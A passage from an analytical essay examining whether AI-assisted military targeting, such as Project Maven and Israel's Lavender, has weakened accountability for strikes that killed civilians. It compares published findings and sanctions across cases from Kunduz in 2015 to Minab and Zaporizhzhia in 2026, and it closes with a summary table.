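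Russia has not publicly named anyone responsible. It also rarely does so when its missiles and human-piloted drones kill Ukrainian civilians, so its silence is weak evidence about autonomous weapons.

### Weaker with machines, or weak throughout

Measured by punishment, accountability was weak throughout. In 2021 The New York Times published a study of more than 1,300 Pentagon assessments of reported civilian casualties in Iraq and Syria, nearly all from before Maven's first known use there. None recorded a finding of wrongdoing or any disciplinary action. The 16 people disciplined over Kunduz were an exception, probably partly because the victims included staff of a famous charity.

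The timing of official explanations gives the erosion claim more support. The Pentagon published its findings on Iran Air 655 in under seven weeks and on Kunduz in under seven months, and it admitted the mistake in Kabul in 19 days. After almost nine months, it had published nothing on Minab. But automation would explain this silence only if officials could not work out why the missile hit the school. Apparently they can, since unnamed officials have described the old database, the lost note and the alerts. Holding back a report until after an election is a political decision, and governments made such decisions long before they had targeting software. Trump and Hegseth have not publicly blamed the software either, though one might expect them to if it had become a standard excuse.

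The software could still have weakened accountability by increasing the number of strikes. Minab attracted attention because more than 100 children died in one place. The military has published no error rate, but if, as an illustration, 1% of the 13,000 targets in the first month were mistakes, there were 130 mistakes, and a general would investigate few of them.

A handful of famous cases cannot isolate the effect of automation. The attacking governments published findings about the two strikes run by people, Kunduz and Kabul, but not about Gaza, Minab or Zaporizhzhia. That split matches the use of automation exactly, but if two of the five cases were picked at random, they would be the two human-run ones one time in ten. The cases also involve three governments with very different habits of disclosure. Three of the cases are American strikes, and if one of those were picked at random as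 the case without findings, it would be Minab a third of the time.

More cases would help isolate the software's effect only if other conditions stayed the same. In *Maven's dawn*, Shabibi (2026) studied early military AI use in Somalia and found that civilian harm had increased, with no evidence that the software reduced it. This counts against claims that such systems had made strikes safer. However, the first Trump administration loosened the rules for strikes in Somalia in 2017, the year the Pentagon set up Project Maven, so the looser rules may have caused some or all of the increase.

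It may not even be clear which strikes used AI. In October 2019, during the American raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria, helicopters fired on a vehicle near the village of Barisha. Shabibi (2026) reports in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* that Maven had detected the vehicle after human observers missed it, and that the ground commander then called in the attack. It killed two men and blew off the arm of a third, Barakat, who said they were farm workers on their way home. The military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review. For years, anyone comparing strikes with and without AI would have counted this one as a strike without it.

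The same uncertainty surrounds Minab. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in March that Hegseth's office had referred questions about AI to Central Command, which declined to comment. To measure the effect of automation, a researcher would need to know, for every strike, whether software had proposed the target, how long a person had looked at it, and what happened after a mistake. Armies probably have much of this on record. Responsible Statecraft proposes independent investigators with a legal right to such data, as in aviation. The crash investigators in Tempe show how much that can achieve. Lewis thinks the greatest risk lies in "whether anyone checks the answer afterwards", which only the armies can do at present.

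In the table below, "none known" means that nothing is public. An army may have disciplined someone in secret.

| Case | Who or what chose the target | Who approved it, and how long that took | Official findings | Who was named | Sanction or payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kunduz, 2015 | Gunship crew, from a description | Ground commander, during the mission | Redacted report after seven months | None of those disciplined | 16 people disciplined, families paid |
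| Kabul, 2021 | Analysts and drone crews | Strike commander, after eight hours of surveillance | Mistake admitted after 19 days, review later | McKenzie, who accepted responsibility | No discipline, payments offered |
| Gaza, from 2023 | Reportedly Lavender and Gospel, which the army calls aids to analysts | Officers, reportedly in about 20 seconds for Lavender | None known on the systems' errors | Nobody over the systems | None known over the systems |
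| Minab, 2026 | Planners using an old database, with the role of AI unclear | Senior commanders, time unknown | Unpublished | Nobody | None known |
| Bakhmut, 2024 | Drones, within a selected area | Nobody approved individual targets | None known | Nobody | None known |
| Zaporizhzhia, 2026 | Operators chose fuel tanks, and the drone flew itself | Operators, before launch | None known from Russia | Nobody | None known |
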